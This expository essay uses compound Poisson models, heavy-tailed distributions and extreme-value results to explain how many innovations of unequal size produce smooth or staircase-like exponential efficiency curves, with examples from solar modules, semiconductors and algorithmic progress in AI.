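# When many heavy-tailed innovations add up to a smooth aggregate trend

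## Efficiency curves, innovation sizes and heavy tails

Many technologies improve at a fairly steady percentage rate for decades. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) put the average fall in the price of solar modules at about 10% a year since 1980, and they found roughly exponential declines, at very different rates, in many other technologies. The innovations behind these trends are much less regular, since most are small adjustments and a few change the whole field. A fairly steady rate of improvement may therefore be the sum of steps of very unequal size.

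*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) starts from an earlier estimate that better algorithms made training language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Adding up the gains from individual changes, it could account for a factor of 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, 72% of that came from a single change, the move from an older type of neural network (the LSTM) to the transformer, the design behind modern language models. The 72% rests on extrapolating from small experiments to much larger training runs, so the exact share could change a fair amount, but it still fits poorly with the idea that progress is a long series of small steps.

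### Why steady growth is a straight line

An efficiency curve shows how much output or performance a unit of resource yields over time, or how much of the resource a fixed result requires. The resource can be money, energy, labour or computation. For solar modules, one can plot watts per dollar, which rises, or dollars per watt, which falls. These are reciprocals, so either can be used.

The choice of measure matters more in AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls one model more efficient than another if it reaches the same performance with less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures progress both this way and as the rise in capability at a fixed computing budget. Capability scores have no natural unit like the watt, so a trend that is a straight line on one measure may not be straight on the other.

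Suppose efficiency E grows by a constant fraction r each year. Then

E(t) = E(0)·(1 + r)^t,

and taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

ln E(t) = ln E(0) + t·ln(1 + r).

The right-hand side is a straight line in t with slope ln(1 + r). At 10% a year, efficiency goes from 1 to 2.59 in ten years and to 6.73 in twenty, so an ordinary plot bends upward. Its logarithm goes up by 0.095 every year. Farmer and Lafond write the same relation for costs as p_t = p_0·e^(μt), where μ is negative for a technology that is getting cheaper.

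A technology need not have such a slope. In the same data, the price of coal fluctuated within a factor of about three over 150 years with no long-term trend, and nuclear electricity mostly became more expensive.

### Gain factors multiply, log-gains add

An innovation's gain factor is the number by which it multiplies efficiency, and its log-gain is the natural logarithm of that factor. For example, if a technology has three innovations with gain factors of 1.05, 1.2 and 3, together they multiply efficiency by 1.05 × 1.2 × 3 = 3.78. Their log-gains are 0.049, 0.182 and 1.099, which add up to 1.330, the logarithm of 3.78. The largest innovation supplies 1.099/1.330, or about 83%, of the total log-gain. The 20% improvement supplies 14%, and the 5% improvement less than 4%.

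We measure gains in logarithms because otherwise the credit an innovation gets depends on the order of events. If the threefold gain comes first, it lifts efficiency from 1 to 3, which is 72% of the whole rise from 1 to 3.78. If the same gain comes last, it lifts efficiency from 1.26 to 3.78, which is 91% of the rise. Its log-gain is 1.099 in both cases.

If the three innovations arrive in successive years, efficiency rises unevenly, by 5%, then 20%, then 200%. But someone who measured only at the start and the end would compute average growth of 56% a year and could draw a straight line through the two points. How smooth a curve looks therefore depends partly on how often people measure it.

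### Tails

When there are hundreds of innovations, it is more practical to describe their sizes with a probability distribution than to list them. The tail of the distribution matters most here. It is the probability P(X > x) that a randomly drawn size X exceeds some large value x.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if its chance of very large values falls more slowly than any exponential. *Insights into Tail-Based and Order Statistics* (2025) gives this condition as P(X > x) ≫ e^(−sx) for large x and every positive s. City sizes are a typical heavy-tailed quantity, while human heights have hardly any tail. Newman notes in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* that the largest American city has at least 150,000 times the population of the smallest town, whereas the tallest person on record was only 4.8 times as tall as the shortest.

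The terminology varies. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, Taleb (2020) avoids "heavy tails" because he considers it ambiguous, and reserves "fat tails" for the most extreme cases, especially power laws.

Three distributions cover most of what follows.

The exponential distribution has P(X > x) = e^(−x/θ), where θ is the mean. Each increase of θ in x divides this probability by e, or about 2.7. A draw exceeds ten times the mean about once in 22,000 draws, and in practice never exceeds a hundred times the mean. The exponential distribution marks the border between light and heavy tails and is not itself heavy-tailed.

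The Pareto distribution has P(X > x) = (x_min/x)^α for every x above a minimum x_min. Here it is each *doubling* of x that cuts the chance by a fixed factor, namely 2^α. The exponent α is the tail index, and the lower it is, the more weight lies on rare large values. Plenty of distributions follow a power law only far out, where P(X > x) ≈ C·x^(−α) for some constant C, and the tail index means the same thing for them. (Newman's exponents describe the probability density instead of the tail, so they are larger by one: his 2.5 is a tail index of 1.5.)

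A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. If the logarithm has standard deviation s, the mean is e^(s²/2) times the median. With s = 2, the mean is more than seven times the median, and one draw in a thousand is more than about 480 times the median. The lognormal is heavy-tailed, but its tail eventually falls faster than any power law's.

The table gives the chance that a Pareto draw exceeds 10, 100 and 1,000 times the minimum.

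| Draw exceeds | α = 3 | α = 1.5 | α = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × minimum | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 5 |
| 100 × minimum | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 25 |
| 1,000 × minimum | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 126 |

A few hundred innovations will probably include none larger than ten times the minimum size if α = 3, but a couple larger than a thousand times the minimum if α = 0.7.

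### When the mean and the variance exist

The tail index α also determines whether a distribution has a finite mean and variance. The k-th moment of a Pareto distribution, the average of X^k, is the integral of x^k times the density. The density is proportional to x^(−α−1), so the integrand is proportional to x^(k−α−1), and its integral out to infinity is finite only if k is less than α. The mean (k = 1) is therefore finite only if α is above 1, and the variance, which needs k = 2, only if α is above 2. When the mean is finite, it equals x_min·α/(α − 1), which is 1.5 times the minimum for α = 3 and 3 times the minimum for α = 1.5. The exponential and lognormal distributions have finite moments of every order.

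Newman explains that when a distribution has an infinite mean, every finite sample still has an ordinary average, but that average is no guide to the next sample. The average may be modest for many samples in a row and then jump because of one enormous draw. An infinite variance with a finite mean (α between 1 and 2) is a milder case, because the average settles down in the long run, although the measured spread keeps growing as the sample grows. Of the twelve exponents Newman estimated, five correspond to tail indices between 1 and 2, including those for city populations, telephone calls and personal fortunes. Another three, for wars, solar flares and family names, correspond to tail indices below 1.

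### The tail of what?

Log-gains accumulate on an efficiency curve, and they need not be heavy-tailed even when the gain factors are.

Suppose gain factors F follow a Pareto distribution with minimum 1, so that P(F > f) = f^(−α). The log-gain X = ln F exceeds x exactly when F exceeds e^x, which happens with probability e^(−αx). So X has an exponential distribution, which is not heavy-tailed, and its mean is 1/α. Even at α = 0.7, where the gain factors have no finite mean, the log-gains have a mean of about 1.43 and a finite variance.

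A Pareto distribution of the log-gains themselves is a far stronger assumption. If the smallest innovation is a 5% improvement, a log-gain ten times as large is a gain factor of 1.05^10, or about 1.63, which is a good but ordinary advance. A log-gain a hundred times as large is a factor of about 131, and one a thousand times as large is a factor of about 10^21. No single innovation improves a technology that much, so if log-gains follow a power law, they can only do so over a limited range.

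There is plenty of evidence on the tail of the distribution of real innovations, but most of it concerns money. Minniti, Parello and Segerstrom (2008), in *A Schumpeterian Growth Model with Heterogenous Firms*, review studies of the profits, values and citations of patents. These studies consistently find an extremely skewed distribution, but often cannot distinguish a Pareto from a lognormal. In one study of German and American patents, a Pareto fitted the most valuable patents well, while a lognormal fitted the whole range better.

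Sornette and Zajdenweber argue in *Economic returns of research* that a few major innovations may supply a sizeable fraction of the wealth created by research, with a tail index of about 1.5. They took that index from the box-office revenues of films because they lacked data on research itself. The analogy is weak evidence about research, and even solid data on profits would not show how much each innovation improves efficiency. A patent can earn a fortune because its market is huge while improving efficiency by only 2%. This evidence makes very unequal innovation sizes plausible, but it does not determine the tail index of log-gains.

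### A base model

The simplest way to turn innovation sizes into a curve is the compound Poisson model. Innovations arrive at random, at an average rate of λ a year. The arrivals have no memory: the chance of one next month is the same whether last month brought three or none. Each innovation adds a log-gain, which is an independent draw from one fixed distribution, and between arrivals efficiency stays flat. In symbols,

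ln E(t) = ln E(0) + X_1 + X_2 + … + X_N(t),

where X_1, X_2 and so on are the log-gains and N(t) is the number of innovations up to time t. N(t) follows a Poisson distribution with mean λt, so the probability of exactly n innovations is e^(−λt)·(λt)^n/n!.

If the log-gains have a finite mean m, the expected value of ln E(t) rises in a straight line, by λm a year, but an actual history can look quite different. An average of six innovations a year with a mean log-gain of 0.05 gives an expected rise of 0.3 a year, equivalent to steady growth of about 35%. An average of one innovation every two years with a mean log-gain of 0.6 gives the same expected rise. The first technology has a year without innovation about once in 400 years, while the second has no innovation in 61% of years, so its curve is a staircase.

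Economists have long used models closely related to this one. *Quality Ladders in the Theory of Growth* (Grossman and Helpman, 1989) models an economy in which each product's quality rises in steps at random times, but the whole economy grows at a constant rate because it averages over a continuum of sectors. *Optimal Timing of Technology Adoption* (Farzin, Huisman and Kort, 1998) treats both the arrival and the size of improvements as uncertain.

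Armerin (2020), in *Investments with Declining Cost Following a Lévy Process*, applies the model directly to the cost of an investment, which starts at i and falls to i·e^(−Z), where Z can be a compound Poisson sum, and works out the case of exponentially distributed jumps in Z. Minniti and colleagues instead let quality improvements arrive at a Poisson rate with Pareto-distributed gain factors. By the calculation above, exponential jumps and Pareto gain factors are the same assumption about step size, with Armerin's expressed in logarithms.

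The model is a starting point, and parts of it are surely wrong. Real breakthroughs seem to bunch together. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) describes occasional radical innovations that each open up a run of incremental ones, which makes progress more variable than memoryless arrivals would. Log-gains are also not always additive. Gundlach and colleagues tested changes one at a time, and multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold rise in efficiency. Combining the changes raised efficiency only 7.9-fold, which is about a third less than predicted in logarithms.

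Even so, the base model is precise enough for us to answer the puzzle. Many modest log-gains can average out, but if the tail index is low enough, one log-gain can dominate the sum. When does a sum of unequal log-gains look smooth? And how much can we infer from a smooth measured curve about the sizes of the underlying innovations?

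## How many modest gains produce a steady exponential trend

Suppose a technology receives 20 innovations a year on average, with a mean log-gain of 0.05, or roughly a 5% improvement each. In the compound Poisson model, its drift (the average yearly change in log efficiency) is 20 × 0.05 = 1.0. Efficiency therefore grows by a factor of about 2.7 in an average year and about 22,000 in ten years. Few technologies improve that fast, but Gundlach and colleagues started from a similar estimate for language models, 22,000-fold in eleven years.

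This is only the average over all the histories the technology might have had. Whether its actual curve looks straight depends on how far a single history tends to stray from the average.

### The mean and variance of the total

Both the number of innovations and their sizes vary. Write m for the mean log-gain and σ² for its variance. If exactly n innovations arrive in T years, their total has mean nm and variance nσ², because the variances of independent quantities add up. But n is itself random. A Poisson count has a variance equal to its mean, λT, and each extra or missing innovation shifts the total by m on average, which contributes a further m²λT. Altogether:

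mean of the total = λmT

variance of the total = λTσ² + λTm² = λE[X²]T

Here E[X²] is the average squared log-gain, which equals σ² + m².

If the log-gains in the example follow an exponential distribution, their standard deviation equals their mean, so E[X²] = 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005. The variance is then 20 × 0.005 = 0.1 a year, and the yearly standard deviation is √0.1, or about 0.32. Half of that variance comes from variation in the number of innovations per year, which is typically 20 give or take four or five, rather than from their unequal sizes. Even if every innovation had a log-gain of exactly 0.05, the yearly standard deviation would be 0.22.

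Over ten years the variance grows to 1.0, so the total is 10 ± 1.0. The spread has roughly tripled since the first year, but the total has grown tenfold, so the spread has gone from 32% of the total to 10%. After forty years it is 40 ± 2.0, or 5%. In general,

standard deviation / mean = √(E[X²]/m²) / √(λT).

The relative wobble is inversely proportional to the square root of the expected number of innovations, λT, whether that number is large because innovations are frequent or because the record is long. The mean log-gain cancels out, so if every log-gain were a tenth as large, the curve would be a tenth as steep but just as smooth in relative terms.

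### The line and the deviations from it

Two classical theorems stand behind this calculation, and they do different jobs.

By the law of large numbers, the average of independent draws from a distribution with a finite mean settles at that mean as the number of draws grows. If log-gains arrive at a constant rate λ per year and have mean m, the average yearly gain therefore settles at λm, which is the slope of the straight line. The law holds even if the variance is infinite, although the average then settles more slowly.

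The central limit theorem gives the size and shape of the deviations. It requires a finite variance as well as independent draws from one distribution. Subtract λmT from the total log-gain and divide by √(λE[X²]T), and the distribution of the result approaches the standard normal curve as λT grows, whatever the distribution of the individual gains looked like. So about two thirds of histories end within one standard deviation of the mean, and about 95% within two. In the example, two thirds of ten-year histories end with log efficiency up by between 9 and 11. In ordinary units, that is anywhere from 8,100-fold to 60,000-fold. (How many innovations it takes before the normal curve is a good approximation depends heavily on the tail.)

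The law of large numbers steadies the slope of the curve, but it does not return the level to any particular line. An unusually good year raises the whole later path, because nothing in the model reverses the extra gain. Farmer and Lafond call this a geometric random walk with drift. They contrast it with the trend-stationary model more common in earlier work on Moore's law, in which yearly values scatter around a fixed line. In a random walk the shocks accumulate, so forecast errors grow with the horizon even for a forecaster who knows the drift and volatility exactly.

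The curve looks straighter on a chart than these numbers suggest, because a line drawn through the first and last points already includes the whole decade's luck in its slope. The gap between the curve and the line tends to be widest at the midpoint, where its standard deviation is only 0.5 on a vertical axis that covers about 10.

### Why a mildly heavy tail changes so little

The distribution of sizes affects the wobble only through the ratio E[X²]/m². For a Pareto distribution this ratio is (α − 1)²/(α(α − 2)), which is finite when α is above 2. The table compares five distributions, all with 20 innovations a year and a mean log-gain of 0.05. The last column shows how many equal-sized innovations would produce the same relative wobble over ten years as the 200 unequal ones.

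| Distribution of log-gains | E[X²]/m² | Yearly standard deviation | Total after ten years | Equivalent number of equal gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 1 | 0.22 | 10 ± 0.7 | 200 |
| Pareto, α = 3 | 1.33 | 0.26 | 10 ± 0.8 | 150 |
| Exponential | 2 | 0.32 | 10 ± 1.0 | 100 |
| Lognormal, s = 1 | 2.72 | 0.37 | 10 ± 1.2 | 74 |
| Pareto, α = 2.1 | 5.76 | 0.54 | 10 ± 1.7 | 35 |

The Pareto distribution with α = 3 gives a smoother curve than the exponential, even though only the Pareto is heavy-tailed. Its gains have a minimum size (0.033 here), so most of them lie close together, whereas the exponential produces many tiny gains offset by larger ones. Extremely large gains are more likely under the Pareto, but at α = 3 they are still too rare to add much to the variance. The Pareto curve becomes rougher than the exponential one only when α falls below about 2.4. The wobble also grows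 only with the square root of E[X²], so E[X²] must quadruple for the wobble to double.

The yearly standard deviation grows as α falls toward 2. It reaches 1.6 at α = 2.01, and at α = 2 the variance is infinite, so the calculation no longer applies. Even a finite variance doesn't guarantee a smooth curve. For example, a lognormal with s = 2 gives 10 ± 5.2 after ten years.

Within these limits, progress can be steady even when innovations differ greatly in size. If their sizes are exponentially distributed, the largest tenth of innovations supply about a third of all progress. The largest single innovation over ten years then has an expected log-gain of about 0.29, a factor of 1.34. At α = 2.1, the largest typically has a log-gain of about 0.39, a factor of nearly 1.5.

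A few large innovations can occur, and engineers may remember them as turning points, without being visible in the efficiency curve. Suppose the technology with exponential sizes receives one extra innovation with a gain factor of 1.5. That year's growth is then about 1.4 instead of the expected 1.0, but chance alone produces growth at least that high in about one year in ten. On a ten-year chart, the jump takes up 4% of the height. A threefold gain is harder to miss, because it raises one year's growth by 3.5 standard deviations. But if the record has only one point every five years, the same gain amounts to 1.6 standard deviations, which chance alone would match in about one interval in fifteen.

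*The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) also ties smoothness to the number of comparable contributors, in this case the parts of a design. Its model treats a technology as a set of components whose costs add up. Each innovation attempt picks a component at random, draws new costs for it and the components that depend on it, and keeps them only if they lower the group's combined cost. In one simulated design, four components tied for slowest to improve and together came to dominate the total cost, which fell steadily because luck averaged out over the four. In another, a single component was the slowest. Improvements to it were rare but sometimes dramatic, and the total cost fell in irregular steps. This suggests that a fairly smooth curve does not need hundreds of contributors if they have similar weight.

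### Gains that move together

Economists have applied the same averaging argument to whole economies, where it predicts too little volatility. In a simple case from *Economic Networks* (2022), n firms of equal size have independent growth shocks with standard deviation σ, so the growth of total output has standard deviation σ/√n. With a million firms, roughly the number in the United States, total output growth would be a thousandth as volatile as a single firm's, but real GDP growth is far more volatile than that. One proposed reason, described in *Mandelbrot, Financial Markets and the Origins of "Econophysics"* (2026), is that firm sizes are so unequal that a few top firms dominate, which makes the effective number of independent contributors small. The shocks may also not be independent, a possibility that matters just as much for innovations.

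Suppose every pair of log-gains has correlation ρ. The variance of the average of n gains is then

σ²/n + ρσ²·(n − 1)/n.

As n grows, the first term goes to zero and the second tends to ρσ², so the variance of the average never falls below ρσ², however many innovations there are. With independent gains, the running example with exponential sizes gives 10 ± 1.0 after ten years and 100 ± 3 after a century. A correlation of 0.05, which would go undetected in most data sets, widens these to 10 ± 2.4 and 100 ± 23. Averaging thousands of gains with this correlation reduces uncertainty only about as much as averaging 20 independent ones.

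How correlation between gains affects the curve depends on where the correlation comes from. If it is equally strong for gains a year apart and gains fifty years apart, the likely cause is something that affects the technology's whole history, such as how much room for improvement the underlying physics leaves. For a given value of that shared factor, the gains may be independent, and each history is then a nearly straight line whose slope is uncertain. Observers of a single technology would see a smooth trend and no sign of correlation. They would detect the correlation only by comparing many technologies and finding that the slopes differ by more than chance would explain.

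Correlation that fades with time bends the curve within a single record. For example, a new design may make improvements easier for several years and then stop helping. If the growth rates of neighbouring years have a correlation of 0.5, those two years apart 0.25, and so on, the ten-year total in the example becomes 10 ± 1.6. The effect of this kind of correlation averages out only over many such periods, so a record needs to be much longer to look equally smooth.

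There is some evidence that innovations move together. *Universalities in the Avalanche Dynamics of Novelties and Non-Novelties* (2025) reports that earlier studies of innovation systems found that the variance of the number of novelties grows roughly with the square of the mean, whereas it would grow in proportion to the mean if novelties arrived independently. When the variance grows with the square of the mean, fluctuations relative to the mean do not shrink as the mean grows. These systems are sequences of elements, such as the words of a text, and a novelty is the first appearance of an element, so the result applies only loosely to engineering.

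*Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) lists among the known facts about technologies that the noise in their log-performance curves is proportional to the slope. In the base model, by contrast, a technology with four times as many innovations as another has four times the drift but only twice the yearly standard deviation. Correlated gains would make the noise proportional to the slope. Fast technologies having larger gains rather than more of them would have the same effect, even if the gains were independent, so this evidence alone cannot separate the two explanations.

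### When the arrival rate changes

In the base model, λ is also constant. If λ varies from year to year, the expected total after T years is m times the sum of the yearly rates, and the slope of the curve rises or falls with the rate. More innovations reduce the curve's relative noise but do not straighten it.

*Long Waves* (Silverberg, 2003) reviews attempts to measure arrival rates from historical lists of "basic" innovations, the radical kind that can open up new industries. Silverberg and Lehnert tested several such lists and found that the arrival rate grew by 0.5% to 1% a year. If the rate in the running example grew by 1% a year, the expected total after ten years would be 10.5, compared with 10 at a constant rate. That difference is half a standard deviation and would be practically invisible. After fifty years the expected total would be 65, compared with 50, and the upward bend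 would be clear.

The lists also show more bunching than the base model allows. Even with the trend removed, the yearly counts vary more than they would under a Poisson process. Silverberg and Verspagen (2003), in *Breaking the waves*, tested several precise definitions of clustering and found support only for the weakest, this excess variance. Silverberg's review adds that tests for regular cycles and persistent clusters were negative. By contrast, De Groot and Franses (2005), in *Cycles in basic innovations*, fitted a model with cycles to yearly counts from 1764 to 1976 and found cycle lengths of 5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years. The case for regular cycles still looks weak, because the longest of these would fit into the record only three and a half times and the lists rest on expert judgement and disputed dates.

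The shape of an efficiency curve depends more on whether the yearly counts are independent or follow long cycles than on the excess variance itself. If the counts had twice the Poisson variance but were independent from one year to the next, the yearly standard deviation in the example would rise from 0.32 to 0.39, and the wobble would still shrink with the square root of time. Long cycles in the counts, by contrast, would leave visible waves in the curve.

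A rate can also fall because of progress already made. The simplest version of the model used by McNerney and colleagues, which Muth studied first, has a single component. Each attempt draws a new cost at random between 0 and 1, which replaces the current cost if it is lower. A successful attempt halves the cost on average, however low the cost already is, so the log-gains keep the same exponential distribution, with mean 1. But the chance of success equals the current cost, so at a cost of 0.01, a success takes 100 attempts on average. After t attempts the average cost is 1/(1 + t), and the curve flattens steadily when plotted with cost on a logarithmic scale.

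A technology that gets harder to improve can still follow a straight line on a log scale if the number of attempts grows exponentially. With 10% more attempts each year, the cost falls by about 9% a year in the long run. The line is straight because growing effort offsets growing difficulty, and averaging explains only why it is smooth.

### Effort that responds to progress

The departures from the base model described so far bend the curve, make it rougher or leave its slope less certain, but another makes it smoother. If people work harder when progress falls behind a target and ease off when it runs ahead, good years tend to follow bad ones and the deviations partly cancel.

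Suppose extra effort makes up a fraction k of any gap within the following year. If the yearly shocks have standard deviation s, the gap between the curve and the target line no longer grows without limit. Its standard deviation settles at

s / √(1 − (1 − k)²).

With s = 0.32 and k = 0.5, the typical deviation from the trend stays at about 0.37, whereas with independent gains it would reach 1.0 after ten years and 2.0 after forty. Making up half of a typical one-year shortfall takes only about three extra innovations, so 23 in the next year instead of the usual 20. Even k = 0.1 holds the deviation to about 0.73. The result is close to the trend-stationary model, in which values scatter around a fixed line. Someone who assumed the gains were independent would conclude that the innovations were smaller and more numerous than they really were.

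Semiconductors are the obvious candidate. Noam (2006), in *Moore's Law at risk from industry of delay*, describes the mechanism in both directions: a chip company that falls behind the expected pace must add engineers, money and partners, and one that gets too far ahead may find no buyers for its designs. The target did not arise by accident. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020) recounts how Gordon Moore and his associates promoted the law throughout the industry, because Intel could keep to it only if other firms developed the necessary materials and equipment. Industry roadmaps later turned it into benchmarks for almost every part of the manufacturing process, according to IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?*

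However, part of the steadiness came from redefining the trend. Mollick (2006) shows that Moore's law was a succession of different laws. In 1965 Moore predicted a doubling every year, and in 1975 he changed this to every two years. People also changed which chips they used as data points, with memory chips replacing processors for a time. A trend line will look more accurate than it was if people redraw it when progress departs from it.

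Mollick's history also contains an example of plain averaging. In 1975 Moore attributed a little over two thirds of the increase in components per chip to larger chips and finer lines, and the rest to cleverer design. Chip size and line width had improved mostly through slow, steady evolution, with little due to any particular breakthrough. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* presents a model in which the level of effort in a field is unimportant for its rate of progress, which is hard to reconcile with correction by effort. If that is right, k is close to zero for most technologies.

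The historical accounts make some correction in semiconductors believable, but they do not give a value for k. In principle, k could be estimated from a long record. Under independence, the typical deviation over forty years should be twice that over ten, whereas the two should be about the same if effort closes the gaps.

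## How rare large gains dominate when the tail index is low

The steady trends described so far relied on a finite variance, which for a power law means a tail index α above 2. If α is between 1 and 2, a trend still emerges, but it takes many more innovations to look smooth. If α is below 1, a single gain can make up a large part of the total, no matter how long the record is.

Real log-gains can follow a power law only over a limited range, but the effect of a low tail index on a sum is easiest to see by assuming an unlimited range.

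### Stable distributions

The sum of two independent, normally distributed quantities is also normally distributed, with a new centre and width. Mathematicians call a distribution stable if it keeps its shape under addition in this way. The normal distribution belongs to a family of stable distributions, each with an index α between 0 and 2. As Taleb explains, adding n draws from a stable distribution multiplies its width by n^(1/α). For the normal distribution α is 2, so the width grows by a factor of √n.

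Only a stable distribution can be the limiting shape of a long sum. A total of 2n gains is the sum of two separate batches of n gains, so if the shape has stopped changing, adding two copies of it must give the same shape. Amir (2019), in *An elementary renormalization-group approach to the Generalized Central Limit Theorem*, uses the same idea to derive how the width grows. If a_n is the width of a total of n gains, then adding m such batches multiplies the width by a_m, so a_mn = a_m·a_n. A power of n satisfies this equation.

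The generalised central limit theorem adds which power it is. For independent gains with a power-law tail of index α below 2,

(X_1 + X_2 + … + X_n − b_n) / a_n

approaches a stable distribution with the same index α, and a_n grows as n^(1/α). The centre b_n depends on whether the mean exists. Berger, Birkner and Yuan (2023), in *Collective vs. individual behaviour for sums of i.i.d. random variables*, give it as n times the mean if α is above 1, and as zero if α is below 1.

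The exponent 1/α comes from the largest gain. Among n gains, the expected number above x is n·C·x^(−α), which equals one when x = (Cn)^(1/α), so the largest gain is typically about that size. *Global fluctuations in physical systems* (Clusel and Bertin, 2008) uses this argument to explain why ordinary averaging fails. With α = 1.5, the largest gain grows as n^0.67, faster than the √n growth of ordinary deviations, so it alone sets the width of the total. At exactly α = 2, the variance is infinite, but the total still approaches a normal distribution after a slightly different rescaling.

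Only a few stable distributions have a simple formula, including the normal (α = 2), the Cauchy (α = 1) and the Lévy (α = 1/2). When gains are never negative, the limit for α below 2 is lopsided, with a power-law tail only on the side of large totals. As Amir notes, its shape depends only on the tail of the individual gains, so the many small innovations hardly affect the total except through their mean, if they have one.

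Sums of heavy-tailed variables can converge slowly to a stable distribution. *The minijets-in-a-jet statistical model and the RMS-flux correlation* (2012), an astrophysics paper on jets, reports that convergence typically takes 10,000 terms for Pareto variables, compared with a few tens for ordinary ones. Stable distributions are therefore only an approximate guide to a technology with a few hundred innovations.

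### Between 1 and 2: a trend that takes longer to appear

When α is between 1 and 2, the law of large numbers still holds. The total grows in proportion to n, its deviations grow as n^(1/α), and the relative wobble is proportional to

n^(1/α) / n = n^(1/α − 1).

At α = 1.5, the wobble relative to the trend shrinks as n^(−1/3), where n is the number of innovations. Halving it takes eight times as many innovations, compared with four times when the variance is finite. At α = 1.2 it takes 64 times as many, and at α = 1.1 about 2,000 times. A trend exists in all these cases, but near α = 1 no realistic record is long enough to show it clearly.

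If the log-gains in the earlier example, with 20 innovations a year and a mean log-gain of 0.05, instead follow a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5, the expected total after ten years is still 10. Its standard deviation is infinite, so we measure spread by the range that contains the middle half of histories. That range is about 8.3 to 10.5, compared with 9.3 to 10.7 for exponentially distributed log-gains. After a century it is about 92 to 102, compared with 98 to 102. The curve would probably still look straight over a century.

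The ranges for α = 1.5 lie mostly below the expected totals of 10 and 100. In the limit of many innovations, a fraction 1/α of histories ends below the expected total, which is two thirds at α = 1.5 and five sixths at α = 1.2. The remaining histories contain an unusually large gain and pull the average up. *Dynamic sampling bias and overdispersion induced by skewed offspring distributions* (2021) describes the same pattern in genetics, in populations where a few individuals have enormous numbers of offspring. The frequency of a rare neutral variant declines steadily in most populations, so its median falls, but rare upward jumps keep its average constant.

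So a typical technology of this kind improves more slowly than λm a year, and extrapolating its past trend leaves out the large gains that have not happened yet.

### Below 1: a rate that depends on the window

When α is below 1, the gains have no finite mean, so the average gain does not settle. The total of n gains grows as n^(1/α), faster than n, because a longer record is more likely to include an enormous gain.

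At α = 0.7, a record ten times as long typically has a total 27 times as large. An observer with a century of data will therefore typically measure a yearly rate of improvement 2.7 times as high as an observer with ten years of data, even though the innovation process is the same. At α = 0.5, the rate would be ten times as high. The process has no long-run rate to estimate, so neither observer has made a mistake.

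When the tail index α is low, the curve of a running sum looks like a staircase at every scale. Amir plots a running sum with α = 0.5, enlarges a stretch that looked flat, and finds large jumps there too. Measuring less often does not smooth the curve, because the jumps in five-year totals are as large relative to the whole as the jumps in monthly totals.

This regime quickly runs into physical limits when applied to log-gains. Suppose the smallest innovation improves efficiency by 0.1% and α is 0.7. With 20 innovations a year, the largest gain would typically be a factor of about 26 in ten years, which is conceivable, but about 10^38 in a century. Tail indices below 1 are easier to imagine for profits or other quantities that aren't measured in logarithms, although the size of the world economy limits those too.

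### The share of the largest gain

The largest gain's share is the largest log-gain divided by the sum of all n log-gains. If the tail index α is above 1, the largest log-gain grows as n^(1/α) and the sum grows as n, so the share falls toward zero as n^(1/α − 1). For α between 1 and 2, the sum's fluctuations relative to its mean shrink at the same rate.

For Pareto gains with α = 3, the typical share (the median largest gain divided by the expected total) falls from about 3.5% with 100 innovations to 0.2% with 10,000. With α = 1.5, it falls from about 9% to 2%. The average share is somewhat higher, at about 3% for α = 1.5 and 10,000 innovations, because a few histories contain an extremely large gain.

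In the example with 20 innovations a year and α = 1.5, the largest innovation of a decade is typically a gain of about 2× and accounts for 7% of the decade's total log-gain. The largest of a century is typically a gain of nearly 30×, which people would remember as a revolution, but it accounts for only about 3% of the century's total.

*Contribution of the Extreme Term in the Sum of Samples* (Nguyen, 2018) collects the main theorems on the largest gain's share of the total. O'Brien showed in 1980 that this share tends to zero if and only if the gains have a finite mean. When the tail index α is below 1, the share keeps varying from one history to the next, however many gains there are. Bingham and Teugels found in 1981 that, in this case, the average ratio of the total to the largest gain tends to 1/(1 − α).

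This limit has a short derivation. Call the largest of n gains M. Each of the other gains is a draw that happened to fall below M, and for large M the average of such a draw is the integral of x times the density up to M:

∫ x·αC·x^(−α−1) dx = α/(1 − α) · C·M^(1−α).

Dividing by M gives α/(1 − α) · C·M^(−α). The last factor, C·M^(−α), is the chance that a new draw would beat the current record. On average that chance is 1/(n + 1), because each of n + 1 draws is equally likely to be the largest. There are n − 1 other gains, so together they add up to α/(1 − α) times the largest, on average, when n is large. Including the largest gain itself,

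E(sum / largest) → 1 + α/(1 − α) = 1/(1 − α).

The result does not depend on the number of gains. Adding more innovations brings in more small gains, but it also raises the largest gain, and the two effects cancel.

The largest gain's average share of the total must then be at least 1 − α, since the average of a reciprocal is never smaller than the reciprocal of the average. *How genealogies are affected by the speed of evolution* (2011) gives the moments of the Poisson–Dirichlet distribution, which describes how a total splits into shares. For a large number of gains with index α below 1, the squared shares add up to 1 − α on average. This sum can never exceed the largest share, so the largest share must again average at least 1 − α.

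The bound is not tight. Nguyen also derives a formula for the whole distribution of the ratio, and integrating it gives the average shares in the last column.

| Tail index α | Average of sum ÷ largest | Lower bound on average share | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 10% | 22% |
| 2/3 | 3 | 33% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50% | 63% |

Nguyen proves that the largest gain's share of the total always rises as α falls, and approaches 100% as α approaches zero. These results assume that the gains are independent. *Self-normalized partial sums of heavy-tailed time series* (2023) extends the theory to gains that depend on one another over time, and the ratio of the sum to its largest term still has a limiting distribution in that case.

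### The single big jump

Suppose we learn that a technology improved far more in some decade than anyone expected. Either many innovations were somewhat better than usual, or one was enormous. For heavy-tailed gains the second explanation is nearly always right if the surprise is large enough, which probability theorists call the principle of a single big jump. Vezzani, Barkai and Burioni (2019), in *The Single Big Jump Principle in Physical Modelling*, state it as

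P(X_1 + … + X_n > x) ≈ P(largest gain > x) ≈ n·P(X > x) for large x.

*Large Deviations Of Sums Mainly Due To Just One Summand* (Pinelis, 2021) shows this for a tail index α below 2. If the sum of the gains exceeds a very large x, then with probability close to 1, exactly one gain exceeds x and the others together are negligible by comparison.

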